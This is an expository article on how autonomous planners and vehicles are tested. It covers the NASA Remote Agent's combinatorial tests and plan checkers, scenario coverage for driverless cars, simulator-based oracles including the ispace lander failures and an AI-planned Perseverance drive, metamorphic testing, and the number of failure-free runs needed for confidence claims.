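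The testers then picked a few values for each parameter. A session could include up to 20 asteroids, and they tried 2 and 20. Exposure settings ran from 1 to 16, and they tried 1, 8 and 16. A test engineer who knew the domain model chose values at which the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change. When the engineer had no intuition about this, they chose a high, a middle and a low value. Smith and colleagues call this selection ad hoc and say it "undoubtedly left coverage gaps".

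Some combinations can never occur in operation, and testing them wastes time because somebody has to find out why they fail. The Remote Agent had two mission profiles, or lists of goals, one for 12 hours and one for six days. The mission's rules divided the possible inputs into three groups: 12-hour plans, which start at the beginning of the profile and never use the engine; six-day plans that start partway through a planning period after a failure; and six-day plans that start on the boundary between two periods. Only plans in the last group could start from a non-idle state.

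A program generated a separate set of tests for each group, so it never produced, for example, a 12-hour case with engine thrust.

### Three ways to combine the values

Suppose a planner has only three parameters. The attitude can be Earth, image or thrust, a turn can last 30, 300, 600 or 1,200 seconds, and the camera can be off or ready. (The Remote Agent's testers used all these values, along with two other turn durations.)

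Exhaustive testing tries every combination, which takes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cases.

All-pairs testing requires any two values of different parameters to appear together in at least one case. The three attitudes and four durations form 12 pairs, and each case contains only one of them, so at least 12 cases are necessary. They are also sufficient. In the table, each cell is one case and gives the camera's state:

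| Attitude | 30 s | 300 s | 600 s | 1,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | off | ready | off | ready |
| Image | ready | off | ready | off |
| Thrust | off | ready | off | ready |

Every row and every column contains both camera states, so the cases also cover every pair that involves the camera.

All-values testing starts from a baseline case that is known to work and changes one parameter at a time. If the baseline is Earth, 30 seconds and camera off, the testers need two more cases for the other attitudes, three for the other durations and one for the other camera state, which makes 7. For n parameters with v₁, v₂, … vₙ values, the number of cases is

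1 + (v₁ − 1) + (v₂ − 1) + … + (vₙ − 1)

Suppose the planner fails whenever the spacecraft is in its thrust attitude and the turn lasts 1,200 seconds. None of the seven all-values cases contains both values, so they all pass. The all-pairs set includes the combination and exposes the fault. But if the fault also requires the camera to be off, the all-pairs set misses it, because the table combines those two values only with the camera ready.

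All-values testing needs the fewest cases when there are few parameters, but it loses this advantage as the number of parameters grows. With four parameters of three values each, exhaustive testing takes 81 cases, while all-values and all-pairs testing take 9 each. Each additional three-value parameter adds two cases to an all-values set. An all-pairs set grows much more slowly because each case sets every parameter and so covers many pairs at once. With 140 parameters, a single case covers 9,730 pairs.

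Smith and colleagues calculated how many test cases would be needed for a proposal with 140 parameters, enough to describe any mission profile with up to three goals of each type. With three values per parameter, all-pairs testing would take 175 cases and all-values testing 884, counting the separate sets for all three groups of inputs. With five values, the totals would be 337 and 1,700. Exhaustive testing with three values per parameter would take a 67-digit number of cases.

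All-pairs cases are harder to diagnose than all-values cases. Each differs from the baseline in several ways, so when one fails, the tester can't easily tell which value is responsible. An all-values case changes only one value, so that value must be involved in any failure. The Remote Agent team therefore used both methods. When an all-pairs case failed, the testers first assumed that it had the same cause as any failed all-values case that shared one of its values. They investigated further only if it still failed after the developers had fixed that bug.

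### What the Remote Agent's tests found

The team's all-pairs set had 126 cases and its all-values set had 119. Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces with other programs, for a total of 267. The text of the same paper gives the total as 289, possibly because somebody counted the 22 interface cases twice. NASA's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* gives the total as 269 and adds that the team repeated the tests for six releases of the software.

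The next table shows the bugs that Smith and colleagues reported. Convergence bugs kept the planner from finding a plan in time, and correctness bugs made it return a wrong one. Engine bugs were in the search program. The column for bugs found in other ways includes bugs from the interface cases and bugs that people came across during development.

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Found only by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways | Share found by the two sets |
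|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

Together, the two sets found 88 percent of the convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. This difference makes sense because the parameters described goals and spacecraft states, which mainly exercise the domain model. None described a late message or a file in the wrong format. NASA's report says the team tested the engines and interfaces mostly as a side effect of testing the models, and it recommends formal methods for the engines.

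These percentages count only bugs somebody found, so the true shares are probably lower. Smith and colleagues suggest a better measure, which is to plant faults in the software and count how many each test set detects. The result would depend on how closely the planted faults resembled real ones.

The all-values cases found 104 bugs, and the all-pairs cases found 25 more, almost half of which were convergence bugs. Smith and colleagues think this is because convergence failures often involve several constraints acting together. They expect that testing every combination of three values would find even fewer new bugs, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one planner. They also don't report how many of the 104 bugs the all-pairs cases would have found on their own, so another team can't use these figures to decide whether it could skip the all-values set.

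#### A bug that needed three values

Neither set found a bug that depended on three durations: how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained before the next navigation session, and how long the spacecraft took to turn from its thrust attitude to the first asteroid. The team found it by chance while integrating the software.

A hypothetical version of this bug shows that the choice of values can matter more than how testers combine them. Suppose the planner struggles when the start-up and the turn together take almost all the time before the session. The testers choose start-up times of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, turns of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and sessions that begin in 60, 120 or 240 minutes. The start-up and the turn together take at most 50 minutes, which always leaves at least 10 minutes to spare, so the testers would miss the bug even if they tried all 27 combinations.

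To find it, they need to know that the difficult cases lie near

start-up time + turn time = time until the session

Testers can then choose values on both sides of this boundary. For example, they could combine a 30-minute start-up and a 20-minute turn with sessions that begin in 49 and 51 minutes. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest using an equation that relates the three durations. Someone has to derive this equation from the domain model, and the Remote Agent's test generator did not use the model's structure.

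### When the mission profile changed

The testers had concentrated on small variations of the 12-hour and six-day profiles because they expected to fly these. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project decided that the Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use, because doing so affected the camera's temperature. The project also limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust. The team replaced the six-day profile with a two-day one, deleting five goals and changing others.

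Smith and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the result. They write that the new profiles exposed no new bugs, but also that the shorter schedule eliminated the slack between activities, which made the planner backtrack more and caused new convergence failures. The first statement may refer only to mistakes in the code or the model, but their own count of bugs includes convergence failures.

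NASA's report supports the second account. It records many new planner problems in the last four months of the project, after formal testing had ended. In most of them, the planner worked as designed but ran out of time. Besides the lost slack, the report points to the values the testers chose. Their longest turn lasted 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour, so no method of combining the chosen values could have tested the longer turns.

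The planner's goals changed again without anyone noticing. While it was writing its first plan in flight, the team saw it backtrack much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The spacecraft and the testbed had different versions of the asteroid file, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, though it still produced a correct plan.

Testing close to the expected goals is reasonable if those goals settle early, which Smith and colleagues say is common in space missions. If the goals change late, the team may discover new faults when there is no time to fix them.

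### Choosing start times by looking for slack

The team could not repeat all the tests for the two-day profile, so it concentrated on varying the time at which the planner might have to write a new plan. A failure could require a plan that starts at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days.

The testers examined the slack in the baseline plans to find how late a plan could start before the planner had to change its structure. For example, suppose a navigation session begins at noon and the spacecraft needs 30 minutes to turn towards the first asteroid. Plans that start at 9:00 and 10:00 can contain the same activities in the same order, so one test can represent both. A plan that starts at 11:45 can't have the spacecraft ready by noon. The boundary is at 11:30, so the most useful tests start just before and after it.

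The team identified 25 boundary times by hand and wrote 88 cases with plans that started at, near or between them. The cases revealed two new bugs. The team calculated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of the possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days. It prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if this happened.

The team therefore ran about one test for every 2,000 start times. (That is a reduction of slightly more than three orders of magnitude, not more than four as stated in NASA's report.) The method works only if people find all the boundaries. If they miss one, the tests on either side of it may pass while plans near it fail. The team used the method only after freezing the model and the code. Before then, any change to the model could have moved the boundaries and required a new analysis.

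### Coverage measures for planners

Smith and colleagues wanted coverage measures that a program could calculate from the domain model, and they proposed two.

Constraint coverage is the share of the model's constraints that the tests exercise. For example, if the spacecraft's engine never fires in any test, the tests haven't exercised the constraint that the spacecraft must hold a constant direction during thrust. A good set of tests would exercise each constraint in each of the ways it can apply. Like line coverage in software testing, constraint coverage doesn't measure interactions, so tests can exercise every constraint separately and still miss a fault that arises when two of them conflict. It also leaves out any constraint that the modeller forgot.

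Goal-interaction coverage concentrates on conflicts between goals. If taking pictures and transmitting data both use power, testers would try too many pictures, too many transmissions, and a mixture that exceeds the power limit. They could skip goals that don't compete for anything. Earlier researchers had written programs that find interactions between goals to speed up planning, but these programs did not handle durations or shared resources such as power, and a spacecraft planner has to handle both.

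Later researchers built a measure based on written requirements. *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2007) uses a criterion called unique first cause, which requires the condition being tested to settle the outcome before any other condition does. PDVer, the tool that tests each condition of a rule separately, automates an approach from that paper.

If a rule allows a turn only when the Sun is distant enough and the radio link works, testing it takes three of the four combinations: both conditions hold, only the Sun condition fails, and only the radio condition fails. The fourth isn't needed because if both conditions fail and the planner refuses to turn, the tester can't tell which one prevented the turn.

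The tester then gives these cases to the planner as goals. To test the Sun condition, the tester asks for a plan in which the spacecraft turns while the Sun is too close and the radio link is up. If the planner finds one, the model lacks the condition. If it doesn't, the result is reassuring, but the planner may have run out of time. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi et al., 2009) evaluates the tool on a standard planning problem about rovers.

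For small programs, testers can get a much stronger guarantee. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, call a set of tests complete if every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one. This holds only under stated assumptions, such as a maximum number of internal states. They construct the tests in four steps:

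1. Group the inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour.
2. Reduce the model to a finite state machine that takes these classes as inputs and produces commands as outputs.
3. Use an existing method to generate a complete set of tests for this machine.
4. Replace each class in the tests with an actual value from it.

One example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. The train's position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the controller can only accelerate, coast or brake. It slows the train when confidence in the measured position falls below 0.9. Confidence levels of 0.95 and 0.99 can therefore belong to one class if everything else is the same, and a single test can represent both.

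The method requires a small set of possible outputs. A planner can produce an enormous number of plans, so the method is better suited to the programs that carry out a plan than to the planner itself. Eder and her co-authors recommend it for individual modules and propose a separate coverage criterion for tests of the whole system. Neither their approach nor PDVer measures how goals compete for resources, which Smith and colleagues considered important.

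### Scenario-based testing of road vehicles

Developers of driverless cars have to choose among even more inputs, because a car shares the road with people whose behaviour it can't control. Developers can test a car by driving it a very long distance, but most of that distance is uneventful. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the PEGASUS project developed a scenario-based method because testing by distance was impractical.

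Engineers usually develop a scenario in three stages:

1. They describe a situation in words, such as another car moving into the lane just ahead of the test car on a motorway. They call this a functional scenario.
2. They choose parameters and give each a range. The test car might travel at 80 to 130 km/h, the gap might be 10 to 50 metres, and the other car might be up to 30 km/h slower. This is a logical scenario.
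3. They choose one value from each range, such as 110 km/h, 20 metres and 20 km/h slower, and run the test. This is a concrete scenario.

To turn ranges into individual runs, engineers have to choose a step size. In steps of 10, the ranges above contain 6, 5 and 4 values, which give 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 runs. Halving the steps increases this to 11 × 9 × 7 = 693. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff, since finer steps require more tests and coarser ones cover less of the range.

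All-pairs testing would cut the 120 runs to 30, but it could leave out the run with the highest speed, the smallest gap and the largest difference in speed. That run may well be the most dangerous. The Remote Agent's tests had the same weakness when a bug depended on three values. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* reports the criticism that such methods of choosing parameters provide no systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

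Engineers also have to decide which combinations are realistic. Drivers may leave larger gaps at higher speeds, so choosing the speed and the gap independently can produce situations that rarely occur. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with practitioners, discusses a method that selects recorded examples of a manoeuvre such as a lane change, learns how the parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant but still found it hard to set a coverage target. The review included no other study on whether tests of end-to-end driving systems are complete.

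#### How companies use scenarios

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies in six countries. Scenario-based testing was a main part of the experts' work. They took scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge and recorded driving, or generated them. They ran large numbers of scenarios in simulation, including rare and dangerous ones, and used test tracks and public roads to check the sensors and the complete vehicle. Several companies also replayed or reconstructed recorded drives.

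One engineer explained that traditional rule-based systems can often be tested with a simple list of objects, but that learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data. This makes coverage harder to measure. Two runs with the same speeds and distances may produce very different camera images if the Sun is low in one, so a list of speeds and distances no longer describes the whole input.

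The companies measured scenario coverage, among other things, but Song and colleagues found that a major gap remained in how they decided whether the evidence was comprehensive enough. The study interviewed only nine experts, seven of them recruited through people the researchers already knew. Still, the interviews suggest that the lack of a good coverage measure is a practical problem for companies as well as a concern for researchers.

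#### Finding missing scenarios

Testing parameter values in smaller steps doesn't help if the situation is missing from the list of test scenarios. A team may test thousands of lane changes and never consider a mattress falling from a lorry.

Some researchers tag recorded situations and estimate how well the recordings cover the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that this method relies on experts to choose the tags and can't detect a kind of situation that has no tag. The paper instead uses clustering, which groups recorded situations by similarity.

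It also describes a calculation by Hauer and colleagues that treats recording traffic like drawing balls from an urn. They assume there is one more category with a given probability and calculate how many recordings are needed to include every category with a chosen level of certainty. A simple version considers only the new category. If it accounts for one situation in 1,000, the chance that n independent recordings all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, so about 3,000 recordings give a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. If it accounts for one situation in 100,000, about 300,000 recordings are needed. The recordings also have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, since recordings made in summer will not include icy roads.

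#### Recent coverage tools

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. Situation coverage includes conditions inside the vehicle as well as around it, and testers can count how often they have generated each situation. A test programme can have high coverage on one measure and low on another. For example, if it tests each requirement once on a dry road, it may cover every requirement but no situation that involves ice.

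Some projects try to improve coverage by sharing scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the SUNRISE project connects separate databases through a common interface, so users can search them all for scenarios that fit a given operating domain. A related project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how representative and complete the combined collection is. More databases should fill some gaps, but they can also repeat the same common situations many times, so the number of scenarios alone is a poor measure of coverage.

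Other tools examine the data that developers already have. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operating domain. It offers a lightweight way to assess coverage, because exposing a system to every unsafe event is impractical. Any such score depends on how someone has defined the full set of possible hazards.

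A simulator that uses a generative model may produce a run that doesn't contain what the tester specified, which is less likely with an ordinary simulator. The model generates the surroundings as the simulated car drives, so a tester who asks for a cyclist crossing in the rain may get a cyclist on a dry road. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore measures coverage after the model has generated a run and before the run counts as evidence.

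Language models can also propose scenarios. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) outlines a system for testing drones in which a language model turns a developer's request into a scenario, runs it in a simulator and suggests further tests based on the results. If a drone searching for a missing person loses its target near dense trees during a gust of wind, the system might try stronger gusts or an earlier loss of satellite positioning. The design is at an early stage, with no results reported yet on how many faults it finds. The paper also leaves open how to divide a limited number of runs between investigating a known failure and exploring untested conditions.

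## Judging whether each run was correct

A test case is useful only if somebody can tell whether the planner's output was right. The Remote Agent's testers automated this decision with two test oracles. One checked whether the planner had returned a plan within its time limit. The other checked whether the plan was correct, so it needed a standard to compare the plan with.

Smith and colleagues judged the plans against separate requirements, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. They saw "little point in validating the model against itself", because the planner builds its plans from the domain model and would repeat any mistakes in it. For the oracle, the team wrote the requirements in first-order logic, a notation for statements about "every" object or "some" object.

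Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the requirements might be incomplete or that the English might not match the logic. Suppose the English forbids taking pictures during thrust, but the logic forbids only pictures that *start* during thrust. An engineer would approve the English, but the oracle would accept a plan in which an exposure starts just before the thrust and continues into it.

### Turning a constraint into a check

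In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe the planchecker, a program that loaded each plan into a database and checked it by running the constraints as queries. Checking a plan this way is much easier than planning, because a planner has to search a huge number of possible plans, while a checker only looks up facts about one.

One of the simpler constraints required every idle period of the ion engine to come directly between two periods of thrust. The planchecker split it into two queries. The first, in logical notation, is

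∀x [Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y))]

This means that every idle period x in the plan has a thrust period y that starts exactly when x ends. The second query requires a thrust period that ends exactly when x starts.

Suppose a plan has thrust from 1:00 to 4:00, an idle period from 4:00 to 5:00, and thrust again from 5:10. The first query fails because no thrust starts at 5:00, but the second succeeds. Because the queries are separate, the planchecker can show the tester that the error is at the end of the idle period, not just that the engine's schedule is wrong.

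The model had over 200 timing constraints, counting each clause separately. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, so a full set of 267 cases would take about nine hours of computer time.

Feather and Smith report checking thousands of test cases against hundreds of flight rules. A single test cycle had fewer than 300 cases, so the thousands presumably include repeated runs on successive releases. Most of the rules seem to be constraints translated from the domain model. If so, the checks mainly show that the planner followed its model. The evidence that the model suited the spacecraft came from the much smaller set of reviewed requirements.

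Smith also found a way to check some of the modellers' work. The planner's language was so restricted that modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints. The database language was less restricted, so he could write the original rule as a single query and run it on the finished plans. If the modellers had split the rule incorrectly, a plan could satisfy all the constraints and still fail this query.

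#### Distinguishing between passes

A plan can satisfy a constraint without testing it. For example, the Remote Agent's 12-hour plans never used the engine, so they automatically satisfied any constraint that applied to every period of thrust. The planchecker reported these trivial passes separately. It also listed constraints that depended on the next plan. For example, a plan might end during an idle period that had to be followed by thrust. For an ordinary pass, the planchecker named the activities that satisfied the constraint.

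The planchecker also checked the rationale that the planner included in each plan, which linked activities to the constraints behind them. It separately worked out which constraints applied and compared them with those in the rationale. A difference meant that either the planner or the planchecker had a fault, even if the schedule looked correct.

Feather, who developed the planchecker, was not an expert on the planner, so he had to check that he understood its language. He ran the planchecker on a plan that an expert had already approved. If it reported many violations, he assumed the mistake was his. Wrongly accepted plans were harder to notice, so he put deliberate errors into real plans to see whether the planchecker caught them.

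### Where the testers' time went

Automatic checking left people with most of the work. The table shows Smith and colleagues' figures for a typical test cycle.

| Task | Work-weeks | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Updating and debugging test cases and tools | 3.0 | 54% |
| Running the cases and the checking programs | 0.1 | 2% |
| Reviewing the results | 1.5 | 27% |
| Filing bug reports | 0.5 | 9% |
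| Confirming that bugs were fixed | 0.5 | 9% |
| Total | 5.6 | 100% |

Faster computers would therefore have saved almost no time. Changing the test tools to suit a new release usually took only a day or two. The testers spent much longer debugging those changes and discovering others that nobody had documented. They found some mistakes only when they reviewed the results, and then had to correct the inputs and repeat the runs.

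During the review, a missing plan was harder to diagnose than a wrong one. Smith and colleagues give eight to ten work-days per cycle for missing plans and two to three for wrong ones. (Together these exceed the table's figure for reviewing results, perhaps because they include some of the work on bug reports.) When a plan was wrong, the oracle identified the activities that broke a requirement, and the analyst could see what surrounded them. With no plan to examine, the analyst had only a record of the planner's search, and either looked for places where the planner had backtracked too much or compared the record with one from a similar case that had succeeded.

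The number of missing plans is also a poor measure of the number of bugs, since fifty failures could have fifty causes or one. Analysts had to group the failures by apparent cause before anyone could estimate the remaining work.

One remedy Smith and colleagues suggest is to let the planner ignore the constraints causing trouble, so it still produces a plan. Suppose the spacecraft can't finish a turn before a navigation session at noon. If the planner ignores the timing constraint, it may return a plan in which the turn overlaps the session, and the analyst can see the conflict at once.

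### Using a simulator as the oracle

Written requirements cover only what somebody thought to write down. A simulator can also reveal effects that nobody listed, such as an instrument overheating during a turn. Frank describes how to compare a plan with a simulation:

1. The planner produces a plan, including the states it predicts, such as the direction and battery charge after each turn.
2. A program refines each action into spacecraft commands and gives the simulator the plan's starting state.
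3. The simulator runs the commands and produces telemetry, as the spacecraft would.
4. Another program turns the telemetry back into the model's states, using definitions written by the modellers.
5. A validator compares the two histories, checking whether each state has the predicted value and starts and ends at the predicted time, within set tolerances.

In one of Frank's examples, the battery starts at 3.5 units. The plan predicts 1.5 units after a turn, but the simulation gives 1.0. The mismatch proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The next table lists the possible causes, all but the last of which appear in Frank's slides. Most of the table's examples are invented.

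| What the tester sees | Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A command fails | The model lacks a condition | The thrusters are too cold to fire |
| A command fails | A condition in the model is wrong | The model permits a turn with 1 unit of charge, but it needs 2 |
| A command fails | The translation into commands is wrong | The sequence fires the thrusters before enabling them |
| The states differ | The model lacks an effect | A turn heats an instrument |
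| The states differ | An effect in the model is wrong | A turn uses 2.5 units, but the model subtracts 2 |
| The states differ | The translation from telemetry is wrong | The cutoff for "pointing" is so low that the spacecraft never seems to stop turning |
| Either | The simulator is wrong | The simulated battery drains faster than the real one |

Frank hoped that software could identify the faulty part of the model and suggest a correction, but he warned that "the error could be almost anywhere". In 2013 he knew of no tools for validating planning models against simulations, so his group was building one.

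The lunar orbiter LADEE shows how large this comparison can be. Its simulator produced data ten times a second. If it updated all of the roughly 25,000 data items each time, one simulated hour would produce 900 million values, which a program would have to reduce to the few dozen states and resources in the planning model. Frank estimates the work of this reduction as at most

TRA + 2SR

where T is the number of data items, R the number of readings of each, A the number of translation rules and S the number of states. The first term is usually far larger, though it assumes that every rule reads every item. The estimate also assumes that each rule uses readings from a single moment. A state such as "has pointed steadily for ten seconds" would need a more complicated rule.

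#### Simulated drives on Mars

Engineers also use simulation to check plans from programs that have no domain model to inspect. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove two routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model. NASA reports that the model used orbital images and slope data to place waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

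According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and looked for hazards. The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there. NASA's statement that the model created the route without human route planners is therefore slightly too strong for the route the rover drove.

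The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA's map of the second drive shows the actual path very close to the planned one. The map is better evidence for the simulation than the number of variables, because it compares a prediction with what happened on Mars. However, it covers only one stretch of ground.

### Checking the simulator itself

If the simulator leaves out something important, a dangerous plan can pass every simulated run. This contributed to the loss of a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace. In its analysis of the flight, ispace (2023) describes what happened on 26 April 2023:

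1. On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The altitude measured by its sensors rose sharply.
2. The software compared this reading with its own estimate of the altitude. The difference was so large that it treated the sensor as faulty and stopped using its measurements.
3. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 kilometres above the surface.
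4. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the ground.

The designers had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor, but they wrongly assumed that such a large jump could only mean a fault.

The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. It concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route. Repeating the same simulations would not have helped. Although the company investigated itself, its conclusion is fairly credible because it blamed its own software and test plan instead of bad luck.

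The company's second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, also after a problem with measuring altitude. This time, ispace (2025) blamed the laser range finder's hardware, which delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. It found no fault in the landing software, and *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports the company's claim that its corrections after the first crash had worked. The range finder had most likely deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected. A simulator with perfectly accurate terrain would miss this fault if it assumed that the range finder worked to specification. The company planned to choose its landing sensors again and test them more extensively, at an additional cost of up to 1.5 billion yen for the next two missions.

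Engineers therefore have to validate both the simulated machine and its simulated surroundings. If the real machine is already operating, they can replay its past commands in the simulator and compare the results with the recorded telemetry. Perseverance's operators had years of such records and still found that their power model underestimated the battery's charge. A company attempting its first landing has no records of its own, so it has to test the sensors separately, compare the simulated ground with maps of the actual route, and repeat that comparison whenever the route changes.

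### Comparing related runs when the right answer is unknown

Sometimes neither a written requirement nor a simulated result settles whether a decision was good. A simulator can show that a robot reached the kitchen, for example, but not whether it could have taken a much shorter route. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether the results of two related runs are consistent.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* illustrates the method with a program that calculates factorials. The 2025 paper points out that if the program gives r for n!, it should give r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. A tester can check this without knowing either factorial. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the general form as

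rᵢ(x, y) → rₒ(P(x), P(y))

Here P is the program, and x and y are two inputs. If the relation rᵢ holds between x and y, the relation rₒ must hold between the outputs P(x) and P(y). The tester usually makes y by changing x in a known way.

The earlier example of Perseverance's scheduler shows how this could work for a planner. The scheduler placed a soil measurement at 10:00 and then had no room for the pictures. If the operators require the measurement to start at 11:00 or later, both activities fit. A perfect planner would never schedule more after a constraint was tightened, so the two runs prove that the first schedule missed a better one. This is not necessarily a bug, because the scheduler's designers had accepted such losses in return for a simple search.

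#### Results for learned policies

Researchers have applied the method mainly to learned policies, which are programs trained to choose each action from the current state instead of planning them all in advance. When a policy fails, the tester needs to know whether it made a mistake or faced an impossible situation. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares harder and easier versions of the same task. If a policy succeeds on the harder version but fails on the easier one, the failure was avoidable. The comparison revealed avoidable failures in three single-player games.

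Other researchers also count unnecessarily expensive solutions as bugs. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, say that a state s is a bug in the policy π if

c(s) > h\*(s)

where c(s) is the cost of the policy's solution from s and h\*(s) is the cost of the cheapest one. If the policy never reaches the goal, c(s) is infinite. Calculating h\* is as hard as optimal planning, but the tester doesn't need its exact value. If the policy's solution costs 12 and any other method finds one that costs 9, then h\* is at most 9 and the state is a bug.

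The other solution can come from a similar state. Suppose a delivery van with 5 litres of fuel reaches its goal at a cost of 9. With 8 litres, the same van should be able to reach it at a cost of 9 or less. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues found bugs much more quickly with oracles based on such comparisons than with existing search-based ones. Sievers and colleagues also obtained solutions by running up to five earlier versions of the same policy, saved during training.

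The table covers states from which the policy failed to reach the goal, in four standard planning problems. It shows the percentage of these states that each oracle proved to be bugs.

| Problem | Search | Comparing similar states | Comparing policies | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 27.3 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 75.0 |
| Satellite observations | 64.6 | 10.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Deliveries | 64.9 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
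| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 0.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

Comparing similar states worked very well for deliveries but poorly on its own for satellites and blocks, so a team would do better to combine methods. The low figures for spanners are hard to interpret because many of the states from which the policy failed may have had no solution.

All these oracles depend on the domain model being correct. If the model lacked the rule that keeps a camera away from the Sun, a dangerous shortcut would count as a better solution, and the oracle would report the safe plan as a bug.

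#### Results for robots and software agents

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four learned planners for a household robot in a simulator. In one run, the robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the researchers added an intermediate goal, which should not have shortened the trip, the robot took only 113 steps.

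The tests used four kinds of change: a detour, a replaced action, a narrower camera view, and different lighting or materials. In an average of 31.9 percent of tests, the changed task took fewer steps than the original. The highest rate was 67.2 percent, for one planner given detours on short tasks, and in 45.9 percent of those tests the changed task took over a fifth fewer steps.

These rates probably overstate how often the planners chose badly. The robot had to explore to find its target, so a detour could help by luck, and a sensible search could still start in the wrong room. In one case, dimmer light made a bed stand out better, and the route fell from 149 steps to 44. That case still reveals a weakness in how the robot recognises objects.

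A relation that doesn't depend on a particular task can work for many robots. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) applied five relations to five models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The tests covered two simulated robots and four tasks, and revealed several types of failure, including some in runs that completed the task.

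For software agents based on language models, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system instead of the agent's words or actions. For example, two differently worded requests for the same meeting should produce the same calendar entry. An agent that books the wrong day both times would still pass.

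## What a number of successful runs proves

A series of successful runs sets an upper limit on how often a system could plausibly fail, but it doesn't show that the system never fails, even if the test oracle judged every run correctly. The limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use.

### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails each run with the same probability p, regardless of the results of the other runs. Each run then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 100 runs on average has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

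To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, testers need enough clean runs that a system with failure probability p would complete them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and C = 0.95, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 runs.

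| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 percent confidence, the number is close to 3/p, so a claim ten times as strong takes about ten times as many runs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that this system is 95 percent likely to be good enough. If a company tested twenty systems that each failed on average once in 100 runs, about one of them would pass all 299 runs by luck.

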